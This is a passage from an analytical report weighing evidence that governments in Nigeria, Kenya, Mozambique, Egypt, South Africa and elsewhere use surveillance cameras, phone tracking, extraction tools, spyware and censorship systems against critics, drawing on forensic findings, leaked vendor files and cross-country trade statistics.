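A clerk with a spreadsheet could do this analysis, so these cases are not evidence that the police used COBWEB. The analysis depends on access to records. The Action Group found that Nigerian police easily obtain call records from phone companies without a warrant, though lawyers told the ICIR that the law requires a court order. The government also made it easier to connect phones to people in December 2020, when it cited insecurity and banditry in ordering that every SIM card be linked to its owner's national identity number. The State Security Service now uses the combined database to locate suspects, according to Mac-Leva.

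Akande and other activists complain that the state finds protesters with tools it claims to lack when the targets are terrorists. The difference is partly technical, because activists keep one number for years so that people can reach them, while armed groups can change SIM cards and camp in forests with few masts. But kidnappers usually have to phone families to negotiate a ransom, which gives police a number to trace. Human Rights Watch notes that after the abductions of November 2025, the president praised the agencies for securing releases but did not disclose whether they had arrested anyone.

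Police also use phone tracking to get money from detainees. People held by Tiger Base, a police unit in Imo State, told the ICIR for *Tapped, tracked, tortured* that officers had tracked their calls. One man says he was never told of any offence and paid heavily for his release after two months.

### A delivery to Kogi State

State governments buy surveillance equipment too. In Kogi State, central Nigeria, The ICIR's *Inside Kogi's alleged spyware crackdown on critics* found a shipping record dated 8 August 2024 for a "Luna module" from InvaSys, a Czech maker of interception tools. The record lists the recipient as the office of the Secretary to the State Government, which coordinates the cabinet and keeps records but has no role in policing. A security expert described Luna as a fake phone mast that nearby phones connect to, allowing its operator to capture calls and messages without the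 phone company's knowledge.

The secretary denied receiving any such equipment. The state's security adviser, Jerry Omodara, neither confirmed nor denied the delivery. He said Kogi buys equipment only to fight bandits, terrorists and kidnappers, that the National Security Adviser must clear each purchase, and that the state gives the equipment to federal agencies to operate. Asked whether the state might target politicians, he replied, "Anybody they track is a criminal." His explanation could account for the purchase but not for why the record names an administrative office.

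The ICIR reports the delivery alongside a long record of repression. At least 15 journalists, bloggers, activists and critics faced arrest, detention or prosecution under Governor Yahaya Bello, who left office in January 2024. The module arrived more than six months later, so it cannot have played a part in those cases. Several involved ordinary deception. In 2016, for example, an officer lured a publisher out of his house by pretending to want an advertisement. In the one recent case, from June 2026, an officer stopped a publisher who was on his way to collect his children from school, and there is no sign that anyone had tracked the publisher's phone.

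The Kogi records do show that a state government can acquire this equipment while disclosing almost nothing about it. Kogi's 2024 budget contains ₦526 million for "security gadgets". The ICIR found that ₦226 million of this was for ICT installation tools and ₦145.5 million for security equipment, labels that could cover almost anything.

### Do purchases follow elections?

Ibezim-Ohaeri and colleagues claim that surveillance purchases peak before elections. The claim can be tested because Ibezim-Ohaeri's *Enabling Digital Authoritarianism in the Name of Counterterrorism* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) dates purchases and attempted purchases mainly to 2010, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, on average one or two years before a general election. If the pattern is real, it suggests that counterterrorism was a pretext.

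Nigeria held general elections in 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2023. On this four-year cycle, half of all years fall one or two years before an election. Counting election years as zero, the average gap to the next election is 1.5 years, so a random list would also come out at "one or two years on average". The table sorts the 12 years by their place in the cycle and adds purchases, budget lines and imports missing from the list.

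| Place in the cycle | Years | On the 2022 list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before an election | 2010, 2014, 2018 | All three | – |
| Two years before | 2013, 2017, 2021 | 2021 | 2013: ₦9.5 billion, mainly for internet monitoring; 2017: ₦648 million for phone forensics |
| Three years before | 2012, 2016, 2020 | 2016 | 2020: ₦295 million for police tracking and equipment |
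| Election year | 2011, 2015, 2019 | None | 2015: ₦10.3 billion for the State Security Service; 2019: peak in surveillance imports |

Of the five listed years, all but 2016 fit the claim. Five years picked at random from these 12 would fit at least as well about 12% of the time. The list also includes every year immediately before an election, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so a narrower claim about those years looks stronger. But the 5% figure makes a coincidence look rarer than it is, because the window was chosen to fit after seeing the dates.

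The omissions matter more because, once they are included, every year in the two pre-election groups has a purchase, but so do four of the other six years. The amounts don't separate the groups either, since the 2015 budget line is larger than the one for 2013. Budgets are usually drafted the year before they take effect, so dating a purchase a year earlier or later can move it into or out of the pattern.

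The police figures after 2021 are similarly mixed. Officials drew up the record 2023 budget before the February 2023 election, which fits the claim. But the large COBWEB payment came that December, ten months after the vote and under a new president. COBWEB's budget also stayed the same from 2024, three years before the next election, to 2025.

Attacks explain the dates about as well as elections do. Boko Haram's war was at its worst in 2014 and 2015, and mass kidnappings in the north-west were a national crisis by 2021, so both explanations fit 2014 and 2021. Attacks explain 2015 better, while elections better explain 2010, when Boko Haram was only beginning to recover. Neither explains 2016 well. A proper test would compare annual spending, adjusted for inflation, with yearly deaths and the election calendar.

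What an agency bought is often better evidence of its purpose than when it bought it. The National Intelligence Agency's 2021 funding included ₦2.93 billion to intercept Thuraya satellite phones, which are most useful in remote areas without masts, where insurgents operate and few opposition organisers do. The other ₦1.93 billion was for intercepting WhatsApp, which is widely used. The Action Group describes contracts with a much clearer political purpose, which politicians used to monitor opponents and to obstruct newspapers they considered unfriendly to a president's re-election campaign. Taking a newspaper offline does nothing to stop Boko Haram, so what such a contract was for is much better evidence of pretext than its date.

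The Action Group also cites corruption as a reason for the purchases, since secrecy lets politicians route contracts through companies they control. Corruption would lead governments to buy whenever they had money to spend, at any point in the electoral cycle, and would help explain why they kept buying after the 2010 cameras had failed.

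## Shorter case reports from other countries

Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria have too much in common to show which conditions matter. Each had a serious problem with armed violence, used Chinese equipment for its street cameras, and had courts and parliaments that rarely restrained the security agencies. Cameroon, Mozambique, Ecuador, Egypt and South Africa each differ from these three in some way, though the evidence about them is thinner.

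### Cameroon's front-page announcement

In late 2016 lawyers and teachers in Cameroon's two English-speaking regions began protesting against the use of French in their courts and schools. In January 2017 the government cut off the internet in both regions, arrested several protest leaders and charged them with terrorism before a military court. The next month it announced a contract with Huawei on the front page of the Cameroon Tribune, the state newspaper. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter) quotes the equipment list: 1,500 cameras for regional capitals and other strategic points, 2,000 portable listening devices with cameras, and nine command centres.

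Carter and Carter cite this as a case of a government advertising its surveillance powers to its own citizens. Such an announcement could deter people from protesting before any cameras were installed. But Cameroon had begun buying Huawei cameras in 2014, and only two of its ten regional capitals are in the English-speaking regions, so the crisis is a better explanation for the publicity than for the purchase. Even the publicity may have been routine, since state newspapers often put new contracts on the front page. It would help to know how the Tribune had covered the earlier cameras.

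The "listening devices" may also be ordinary police radios, which often come with safe city systems. A radio with a built-in camera would fit the description.

Boko Haram has attacked Cameroon's far north since 2014, so the country does have a terrorism problem. The announcement is good evidence of what the government ordered, but not evidence that all the equipment arrived or that police used the cameras on protesters.

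### Where Mozambique's cameras stand

The 11-country study's most specific claim about motive is that Mozambique's cameras are in areas where the opposition is concentrated. IPS's summary presents this as a finding, but Wakabi told CIVICUS only that it was "reportedly" the case. Neither account gives the researchers' method, a count of cameras by district, or a comparison with election results. Wakabi's wording suggests that the researchers relied on other people's reports and did not survey the streets themselves.

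The claim can be partly checked, because the study's count of 450 cameras in Mozambique matches a project that ZTE began in 2014. Nhanale and Nhamirre report in *Surveillance as a mechanism of political control in Mozambique* that those cameras are on important roads in Maputo, the capital, and neighbouring Matola, and on parts of National Road 1, the highway to the north. In the 2013 local elections the ruling party, Frelimo, held Maputo and Matola, while an opposition party won the cities of Beira, Quelimane and Nampula. If the government had mainly wanted to watch opposition strongholds, it would have started with those three cities.

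Maputo was still a political worry for Frelimo because its residents had held large protests over living costs in 2008 and 2010. But the city also had the country's heaviest traffic and a wave of kidnappings for ransom. Fighters from Renamo, the largest opposition party and a former rebel movement, were attacking vehicles on National Road 1 in 2013 and 2014. By the disputed election of October 2024, Maputo and Matola had become centres of opposition support. The cameras may therefore be in opposition areas today because voters there later switched sides. Judging what the government intended would require the voting figures from 2013 and 2014.

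Money is another possible motive. The Mozambican newspaper Canal de Moçambique reported that the government gave the camera contract, without seeking other offers, to a company owned by the son of Armando Guebuza, president until January 2015. The company then subcontracted the work to ZTE, according to Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016).

Guebuza's own testimony is better evidence of the government's attitude. His government, which also began the camera project, had secretly borrowed about $1.5 billion, largely for maritime security. He told a court that it had kept the plan from parliament because Renamo, which held seats there, was an enemy of the state. Renamo had armed men in the bush at the time, so the fear had some basis. But officials who regard the main opposition party as an enemy are likely to use security tools against its politicians.

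Terrorism is a poor explanation for the project, because Mozambique's Islamist insurgency began three years after it, in 2017, in a province more than 1,500 kilometres from Maputo.

The project also included a ZTE-built system for intercepting communications, and the newspaper @Verdade published documents about it in May 2016 (Global Voices 2016). According to Nhanale and Nhamirre, ZTE told officials that the system could read text messages, emails, WhatsApp and Viber. ZTE's claim was probably exaggerated by the time it came out, because WhatsApp had finished encrypting all its messages the month before. The intelligence service has few outside checks on how it uses such a system. Its regulations oblige phone companies to install whatever interception equipment it chooses, although a 2016 law requires a judge's approval. The service's head never has to answer publicly to parliament.

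The government has defended its phone rules more openly than its cameras. After the 2010 protests, organised by text message, it made everyone register their SIM cards, citing public order. When it tightened the rules in 2023, the telecoms regulator said it wanted to be sure that "we are able to track them", meaning the users.

Violence against the opposition in Mozambique is well documented. Abreu and Abdelilah (2026), in *A campaign of disappearances*, count more than 300 deaths between October 2024 and January 2025. Their reporting suggests that people close to Frelimo helped surveil and target opposition members. Surveillance here could include informers and men in parked cars as well as street cameras.

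### Ecuador's emergency number

The surveillance cameras in Ecuador's ECU-911 system are part of an emergency call service, so the government did not need to cite terrorism to install them. Rafael Correa's government began building the system in 2011 with Huawei and the Chinese state company CEIEC, and it grew to about 4,300 cameras. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had followed and intimidated Correa's opponents. A retired colonel who had criticised Correa pointed out a camera overlooking his flat.

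The newspaper's evidence for the video feed is much stronger than its evidence that anyone used it to watch a particular person. The colonel's camera could have been there to watch him or the street. Huawei told the newspaper that it plays no part in deciding how its customers use its technology. Outsiders had few ways of checking because, according to Carter and Carter, contracts between the Chinese and Ecuadorian governments became public only after the Panama Papers leak of 2016.

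Correa left office in 2017. His successor, Lenín Moreno, investigated the agency's abuses and reorganised it, but the Times found that intelligence officers were still receiving the video. If Correa had wanted the feed only to watch his enemies, one would expect Moreno, who had fallen out with him, to cut it. The new government may have kept it because they also found it useful, or because nobody thought to turn it off.

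This kind of transfer may be easier when a system is presented as an emergency service rather than a counterterrorism tool. Members of parliament who would question a spying system have little reason to oppose faster ambulance response, and they are less likely to ask who else receives the pictures.

### Egypt's Western suppliers

Egypt bought from the West as well as from China. In 2019 the American company Honeywell announced that it would build a command centre for the new capital east of Cairo, with more than 6,000 cameras and software to monitor crowds and pick out suspicious people. The study of Chinese surveillance gives a figure of 6,000 cameras for all of Egypt. If that figure comes from the Honeywell project, an American contractor supplied those cameras, whoever made them.

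Egypt bought an internet-monitoring system in 2014 from the French company Nexa Technologies and its sister firm in Dubai. The sale later led to a criminal investigation in France. The stated purpose was to fight terrorism, and Egypt faced real attacks, including from a branch of Islamic State in Sinai. But in December 2013 the government had designated the Muslim Brotherhood a terrorist organisation. The Brotherhood's candidate had won the 2012 presidential election, and the army had removed him a year later. The government blames the Brotherhood for bombings, but the Brotherhood denies responsibility.

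Egypt designated its largest opposition movement a terrorist organisation. As with the Biafran separatists in Nigeria, this let agencies use counterterrorism tools on the movement without departing from the tools' declared purpose. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi told the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2019 that Egypt held no political prisoners. He can say this while thousands of the movement's members are in prison if the law counts them as terrorists.

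The sales are well documented, but there is little public evidence linking either system to a particular arrest. The supplier's nationality mainly affects who can investigate, since a French judge can demand a French company's files but courts outside China have little chance of obtaining Huawei's.

### South Africa's 33,000 cameras

South Africa has an active press, a data-protection regulator and a Constitutional Court that struck down parts of the country's interception law in 2021. On 30 June 2026, March and March and its allies demonstrated for stricter immigration enforcement and the departure of undocumented migrants. *South Africa deploys drones, CCTV cameras ahead of protests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the state prepared with drones, helicopters and 33,000 cameras. The acting police minister, Firoz Cachalia, said the agencies wanted to avoid a repeat of the deadly unrest of July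 2021 (Fabunmi, 2026, *Drones, helicopters, 13,000 officers on standby as South Africa faces protest tension*).

Most of the 33,000 cameras must have been in place before the march, since that many would not be installed for a single event, and many probably belonged to private owners. Moyo describes state and private security systems as becoming intertwined. In eNCA's *Drones, K9 unit, CCTV footage* (2026), a business group said that more than 500 private partners had mobilised resources to support the police. This sharing makes oversight harder, because a tender or budget can show which cameras the police buy but not which feeds a security company lets them watch.

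Lieutenant General Tebello Mosikili, the commander in charge, promised peaceful demonstrators that their constitutional rights "will be protected" (allAfrica, *South Africa*, 2026). Police made about 900 arrests. Officials described the marches as mostly peaceful, with isolated looting and violence (Mashishi, *Police arrest 900 people during protests, including 300 undocumented migrants*, 2026). It is not known whether cameras led to any of the arrests.

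The state had a better reason to watch this protest than most others, because South African campaigns against migrants have turned into deadly attacks on foreigners. Cameras at such a march can protect the migrants it targets. But a third of those arrested were undocumented migrants, so some of the people most threatened by the marchers also had reason to fear the police.

Days after the marches, the Department of Home Affairs advertised for a biometric system with handheld devices for checking suspected foreigners during operations. *Top ICT tenders* (Guest, 2026) reports that officials currently have to verify people's status at an office, and that the department says it must process them within 48 hours. Despite the timing, the marches are unlikely to have prompted the tender, because a department can hardly write one like this in a few days.

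In September the South African police sought body-worn and dashboard cameras with facial recognition. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition*, found that the tender documents did not specify quantities and that no law governed the technology. Demonstrators can learn where fixed cameras are, but officers wearing these cameras could scan a march from inside it.

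Within days, the Information Regulator, which enforces the data-protection act, said that the act prohibits this use of facial recognition by default (van Rooyen, 2026, *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules*). The act has exceptions for law enforcement, so the police may argue that one applies. Still, South Africans were arguing about the system before the police had chosen a supplier, whereas auditors in Mauritius were still trying to read the police's contract years after it was signed.

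In mid-2026 Cape Town's city council stopped using ShotSpotter, an American system that detects gunfire by sound, while it reviewed whether to renew the contract, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). In October the city launched an aerial surveillance unit to fight crime, Polity's *Cape Town launches its own specialised SWAT, aviation policing units* (2026) reports. The mayor promised to "stop at nothing to build our resources and powers". Adams (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Watching the watchers*, concedes that the promise was about policing in general, not cameras.

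### Eight countries compared

| Country | Declared purpose | Main suppliers | Documented use | Official reply | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Murders and other violent crime | Huawei | Tracing people after the November 2020 protests | Police confirm it and call the targets rioters | Strong that police used cameras; weak on how many arrests came from face matches |
| Kenya | Crime and terrorism | Safaricom, with Huawei equipment | Phone records of a government critic obtained without a court order | Safaricom says it follows the law | Strong for phone records; weak for face recognition at marches |
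| Nigeria | Insurgency and kidnapping | ZTE for cameras; several firms for phone tools | Tracking protest organisers through their phones and contacts | Most agencies decline to comment | Fairly strong for phone tracking; weak on which tools they used |
| Cameroon | Public security | Huawei | Front-page announcement during a political crisis | The announcement itself | Strong for the order; none for use on protesters |
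| Mozambique | Public security | ZTE, through a local firm | Cameras reportedly placed in opposition areas | None known on placement | Weak for motive, since crime and traffic also explain the sites |
| Ecuador | Emergency response | CEIEC and Huawei | Video feed to the intelligence agency | Huawei says customers decide on use | Fairly strong for the feed; weak for use on individuals |
| Egypt | Terrorism; security of the new capital | Honeywell, Nexa, Chinese firms | Purchases by a state that classes its main opposition as terrorist | The president denies holding political prisoners | Strong for the sales; weak for particular arrests |
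| South Africa | Preventing unrest | Many, including private camera owners | Watching a lawful protest | Police promise to protect peaceful protesters | Strong for the deployment; none for abuse |

### What a set of cases cannot show

These cases can't show how common abuse is, because reporters are more likely to cover abuse than ordinary use. Carter and Carter cite a count of 700 cities in more than 100 countries with Huawei safe city systems by 2019, and detailed allegations of political use come from a small fraction of them. CSIS's list of nine African buyers includes Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, which seldom appear in such allegations, although Ghana has more cameras than Uganda.

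A small number of reported cases doesn't show that abuse is rare unless we know roughly how often abuse comes to light. Suppose that 100 countries own these systems. If 20 use them on opponents and reporters uncover three-quarters of those cases, the public reads 15 stories. If 60 countries do so and reporters uncover only a quarter of the cases, the public also reads 15 stories.

The chance of discovery also varies with the country. In Carter and Carter's data, Cameroon and Costa Rica rank third and fourth in the world for the value of the equipment and other projects they received from Huawei. Costa Rica's president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other state bodies. In 2020 prosecutors raided the president's offices, senior officials resigned, and the unit closed. In Cameroon, the best-known evidence about the cameras comes from what the government chose to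 print in its own newspaper. Judged by scandals alone, Costa Rica could look like the worse offender.

The cases also provide little evidence of how much the technology adds to political control. Cameroon arrested its protest leaders the month before it announced the Huawei contract, and governments without such systems also find and jail their opponents. To estimate the effect, researchers have to compare countries that bought the technology with similar countries that did not.

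Governments that use their systems properly could correct some of the bias by publishing search logs and results. Tony Roberts, the study's other editor, said the researchers had seen no effort to measure effectiveness in any of the 11 countries, according to ADF Magazine. Without such records, researchers could pick cities at random from the list of buyers and investigate each equally closely, including those where nobody has complained.

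## What phone forensics and leaked company files prove

Evidence of abuse is much better for phones than for cameras, mainly because a phone that police have searched usually goes back to its owner, often with traces of the search still in its files. An activist who suspects a search can take the phone to a laboratory. The record of a face search stays on police servers, so an activist who suspects a face match has to persuade the police to open their logs.

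Most of the findings come from Citizen Lab, a laboratory at the University of Toronto, which has found two kinds of tool on activists' phones. Extraction tools copy a phone's contents while the police are holding it, while spyware stays on the phone and keeps sending out information about its owner.

### From a trace to a name

Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* shows how a laboratory determines who searched a phone. It covers Jordan, where the authorities seized activists' phones during protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the researchers examined three iPhones and one Android phone. They also obtained court records from three other cases.

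The researchers began with traces on the devices. An iPhone keeps an identifier for a machine it has been paired with, and several of the seized iPhones held the same one. That identifier also appears in program files digitally signed by Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells extraction tools to police forces. A digital signature is made with a secret key, so outsiders can't easily forge it. On the Android phone, the trace was an app that someone had installed and soon deleted, and its name appears in another signed Cellebrite file.

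These matches show who made the tool but not which customer used it, so the custody dates matter. The app appeared on the Android phone one day after the authorities seized it. One iPhone had joined two wireless networks at the police Cybercrime Unit's location in Amman. The researchers had high confidence that Cellebrite's products were responsible, but they could not determine how the police had unlocked that iPhone. Its owner, a student, had refused to give the passcode and got the phone back with the code written on a piece of tape.

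Citizen Lab has asked Cellebrite to make its tools leave a mark unique to each customer, so that investigators would not have to infer from dates which customer used them. Cellebrite replied that it does not comment on specifics, and it did not deny the findings.

Court records add details that a device can't show. In one case, the police needed only to check whether a phone was logged in to a particular Facebook account, but they extracted its data far more broadly and found no trace of the account. Two of the study's seven cases were failed attempts, in which the police reported that they could not get past the phone's lock. Court files can also leave out the tool, as in the case of the Android phone's owner, whose file mentions only screenshots that officers took by hand. Kenyan defendants who hope to learn from the prosecution how detectives found them could find the same information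 missing.

### Three phones in Kenya

On 2 May 2025 Kenyan police arrested four filmmakers and accused them of involvement in *Blood Parliament*, a BBC documentary about the killing of protesters in June 2024. The BBC says they had no part in it. The Committee to Protect Journalists reports in *Spyware installed on Kenyan filmmakers' phones in police custody* (2025) that police released the men without charge the next day but kept their devices until July. Citizen Lab then found FlexiSPY on two of the phones. This commercial spyware, sold to parents and employers, can record calls, read messages, track a phone's location and listen through its microphone.

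The third phone belonged to Boniface Mwangi, the anti-corruption activist whom detectives briefly accused of terrorism. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports traces of Cellebrite on it, including the same app name found in Jordan.

| Owner of the phone | Tool | Police seized it (2025) | Date of the traces | Police returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Adagala, filmmaker | FlexiSPY | 2 May | 21 May, 5:17 p.m. | 10 July |
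| Nicholas Wambugu, filmmaker | FlexiSPY | 2 May | 21 May, 5:36 p.m. | 10 July |
| Boniface Mwangi, activist | Cellebrite | 19 July | About 20 and 21 July | 4 September |

*DCI Denies Installing Spyware on Filmmakers’ Devices Linked to BBC Documentary* (Mwakilishi, 2025) gives the installation time for Adagala's phone, and *Filmmaker behind 'Blood Parliament' claims state surveillance via hacked phone* (Walter, 2025) gives the time for Wambugu's. The installations were 19 minutes apart, which suggests that one person handled both phones in a single sitting. A wrong clock is unlikely to explain why the installations appear to come after the seizure, because it would have to be off by almost three weeks.

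Detectives told a court on 1 October 2025 that the allegations were false and that they had searched the devices under a valid warrant. The warrant may well justify the search, but it does not address the complaint about spyware, which would have kept sending data after the police returned the phones. However, the traces cannot show which officer was responsible or whether a superior ordered it.

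Smalley's *Researchers find spyware on phones belonging to Kenyan filmmakers* reports that FlexiSPY is also easier to detect than the far more expensive spyware that governments buy. Laboratories may therefore catch the cheap tools more often. TV47's *4 film makers linked to Blood Parliament documentary claim spyware planted* reports that the researchers could not rule out other spyware or tampering while police held the devices. Consumer software like FlexiSPY is also unlikely to appear in a surveillance budget, so purchase records would miss it.

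The traces on Mwangi's phone date from around the two days in which detectives announced the terrorism accusations and prosecutors brought only an ammunition charge, so the police were using the tool at about the time they were calling him a terrorism suspect. That timing makes his case the best forensic evidence from Kenya of a terrorism accusation and a surveillance tool being used against the same political opponent. Mwangi plans to run for president in 2027.

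But the police had a search warrant, and they might have searched the phone over the ammunition alone. Citizen Lab says Cellebrite could have given them everything on it, but the traces don't show what they copied. Mwangi says he never gave them the password, and the phone no longer had one when they returned it.

Phone searches also expose people other than the owner. In People Daily's *Rights watchdog links Israeli phone extraction technology to surveillance of Boniface Mwangi*, Mwangi says the police already knew about his role in the protest movement from other people's phones.

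### Journalists' phones, and whose phones get tested

*Not Safe for Politics* lists ten countries with reported abuses of Cellebrite's tools. Only the entries for Kenya, Jordan and Serbia rest on forensic examination of a device. The others rest on court papers, officials' statements or news reports, which vary widely in strength.

The evidence from Botswana is strong because it comes from the police. After arresting Oratile Dikologang, the digital editor of a news website, in April 2020, they swore in an affidavit that they had used Cellebrite's tool and an American one to extract thousands of his messages, contacts and files. Nigeria Communications Week's *Nigerian Security Agencies Use Israeli, US Technology for Forensic Surveillance*, which summarises an investigation by the Committee to Protect Journalists, also describes a case in Nigeria. In 2019, soldiers held Uthman Abubakar, an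 editor at the Daily Trust newspaper, for two days, searched his phones and computer, and questioned him about his sources for a story on a military operation. A law-enforcement source said that Nigerian agencies use the same two tools, but nothing published shows which tool the soldiers used on Abubakar's devices.

Forensic evidence can also show that a tool is still being used in a country after its vendor says it stopped selling there. *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* (Krapiva and Oribhabor, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab confirmed Russian authorities used Cellebrite's tool on the activist Andrey Pivovarov after the company claimed to have ended sales in Russia. In *Russia allegedly used a forensics platform to hack an activist's phone* (Tate, 2026), Cellebrite replies that the hardware predates current sanctions and that Russia used it without the company's consent.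 Both accounts can be true because the tool's core functions work without an internet connection, so a trace on a phone is evidence that the tool was used, but not that it was sold recently.

Nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from these cases, because a laboratory examines a phone only if its owner gets it back, suspects something, knows of the laboratory and trusts it. Someone who wipes a returned phone as a precaution will probably destroy the evidence. The owners of the four Jordanian phones asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals, and others presumably stayed away for the same reason. Citizen Lab says it knows of dozens more cases in Jordan. The people who come forward are mostly activists and journalists with contacts abroad, so the findings provide little evidence about ordinary protesters whom police held for a night.

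There is also no comparison group. If Kenyan detectives run Cellebrite on every phone they seize, its traces on Mwangi's phone are routine, and the political decision was to arrest him. Testing phones seized in ordinary burglary cases would help show whether they do. The FlexiSPY finding doesn't have this weakness, because installing spyware on a suspect's phone before returning it is hard to describe as routine evidence-gathering.

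### Interception that leaves the phone untouched

Circles, a company affiliated with the maker of the Pegasus spyware, sells governments a system that locates phones and intercepts calls and texts through weaknesses in the telephone network. This surveillance may leave no trace on the target's phone, so Citizen Lab's *Running in Circles* (2020) looked for the customers instead. It searched the internet for a distinctive naming pattern used by the firewalls protecting Circles systems, found 252 matching addresses and concluded that 25 governments were likely customers.

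The researchers are highly confident about which countries have the systems, but sometimes less confident about which agencies run them. In Nigeria they found two systems. One used internet addresses registered to the headquarters of the Defence Intelligence Agency and was active from June 2015 to April 2017. The other, still active in 2020, was next to a server that the researchers had linked in 2014 to the FinFisher spyware. In Kenya they found one system, whose operator they did not identify.

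Denmark, Belgium and Estonia are also on Citizen Lab's list, so being on it is not evidence of abuse. The evidence of political use in Nigeria comes from the newspaper Premium Times, which found in 2016 that the governors of Bayelsa and Delta states had bought Circles systems to spy on opponents. In Delta, the governor's employees ran the system from his lodge. In Bayelsa, the governor reportedly used it on an election rival and the rival's wife and aides. Citizen Lab's scan found two systems in Nigeria but did not link either to a governor, so it supports the newspaper's account only in showing that Circles had customers in the country.

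The case in Kaduna State is much weaker because it has neither phone forensics nor leaked company files to support it. ICIR's *How Nigerian authorities used technology to tap calls, monitor journalists* found ₦193.6 million in the state's 2017 budget for equipment to intercept and locate kidnappers' calls. Journalists who had criticised the state government say that officers tracked them with such equipment. Segun Onibiyo, a broadcaster, says an inspector phoned him in November 2018 and described exactly where he was. A former state commissioner says that Kaduna gave the equipment to federal agencies and that his office did not control it. If the journalists are right, the equipment was clearly used for something other than its declared purpose, but their phones are unlikely to hold proof.

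### What the companies knew

Device forensics can identify a vendor's product, but company files can also show what the vendor knew. The first large leak of such files came in July 2015, when hackers published about 400 gigabytes of emails, invoices and source code from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker. The files confirmed that Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency was a customer. Citizen Lab had already reported attempts to infect the devices of Ethiopian journalists in exile with the company's spyware, and the emails show that the company raised these allegations with the agency. The Ethiopian side defended targeting one person by saying the target was a leader of Ginbot 7, an opposition group that Ethiopia had classed as terrorist. The company went on discussing further business with the agency.

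Some other customers gave similar assurances, and others gave none. Chile's Investigations Police said they used the spyware only to prosecute crimes and with a judge's prior approval. In the United Arab Emirates, the spyware was acquired by a company in a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, later the national security adviser. The company used it in 2012 against the activist Ahmed Mansoor.

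Emails filed in an Israeli lawsuit suggest that Circles, a surveillance vendor, sent people's locations and call records to the Emirates' Supreme Council on National Security, apparently to demonstrate its product. If the emails are genuine, the company's staff handled targets' data themselves as well as selling the product.

The largest recent leak concerns internet filtering. On 11 September 2025 a hacktivist group published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company co-founded by Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall. Reporters and rights groups had already spent almost a year studying the documents. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the files show the company's technology deployed in China, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan.

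Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million website names from the leaked Geedge files and tested whether networks in several countries blocked them. Pakistan blocked 113,796 and Myanmar 3,131. These figures don't measure the size of Geedge's blocklists. Pakistan blocked 1.6% of the leaked names, compared with 1.9% of names on an ordinary list of popular sites, and Myanmar also blocked a smaller share of the leaked names than of the popular ones. The leak contains few actual blocklists because they belong to customers. The evidence that Geedge equipped these countries therefore comes from its deployment records, and the tests add little to it.

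The researchers had no connection in Ethiopia from which to test, but the leak contains large files with the company's code for Ethiopia. These list website names that seem to come from monitoring live traffic. The files were in the repositories of a research laboratory that InterSecLab, one of the groups that analysed the leak, places at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This fits the finding in Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) that the company shared data about its clients' internet users with a Chinese laboratory.

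Global Voices reports that Geedge's staff also continued to manage clients' systems remotely from China. In The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025), an expert describes vendors sending teams to install equipment at internet providers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that clients can receive new features, first tested in China, through software updates. Given this involvement and the product's purpose, Geedge almost certainly knew that its customers were censoring the internet. The files are much better evidence of engineers' involvement than the witnesses' accounts of Huawei staff in Uganda, but they concern a different company and product.

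### From phones to cameras

Most of these tools involve little AI. Police can copy a phone, intercept a call or block a website without software that recognises faces or predicts behaviour. Geedge's files include a folder called "intelligence-learning-engine" with plug-ins for finding servers that help people evade censorship. The plug-ins may use machine learning, but the folder's name is weak evidence of that.

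Some inference about cameras is still reasonable, because the same agencies often search phones and use cameras. Detectives who copied an opposition politician's phone would probably be willing to search camera footage for his face. But police who can open phones have less need of face matches for people they already know, because phones hold messages and contacts that cameras can't supply.

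## What cross-country statistics show

Two teams have compared many countries at once, which can fill some of the gaps that single cases leave. One team, at American and British universities, examined who sells surveillance AI to whom and when. The other, the political scientists Carter and Carter, examined what happened to online repression after Huawei projects arrived.

### Who sells surveillance AI to whom

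For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a list of international deals in facial recognition and related technology from 2008 to 2021. They started with 1,300 sources cited in a Carnegie Endowment report, 313 of which described an actual deal. They then used software to search company websites and news reports for more, and research assistants checked the results. The list has 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies, where China made 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States made 211 deals with 57.

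China exports a lot of goods, so a lead in surveillance AI might only reflect the size of its economy. To account for this, the researchers gathered UN trade figures on 16 groups of other advanced goods, in fields such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether the first sold the second any surveillance AI, and whether it sold any goods from each of the 16 groups. After adjusting for distance and the size of both economies, they found that China was about as likely as other exporters to sell the other goods to a given country. Its advantage over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for those goods.

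The same method shows a political tilt in China's sales of surveillance AI. China sells most advanced goods to democracies and autocracies alike. Relative to that pattern, it was 22 percentage points more likely to have a surveillance AI deal with an autocracy or weak democracy than with a mature democracy, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. The equivalent American figure was close to zero.

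Despite this tilt, the average mature democracy in the sample made more import deals than the average autocracy or weak democracy, 18 against 8.5 across all suppliers. China divides its own deals almost equally between the two groups. It stands out because other exporters sell much less to autocracies and weak democracies.

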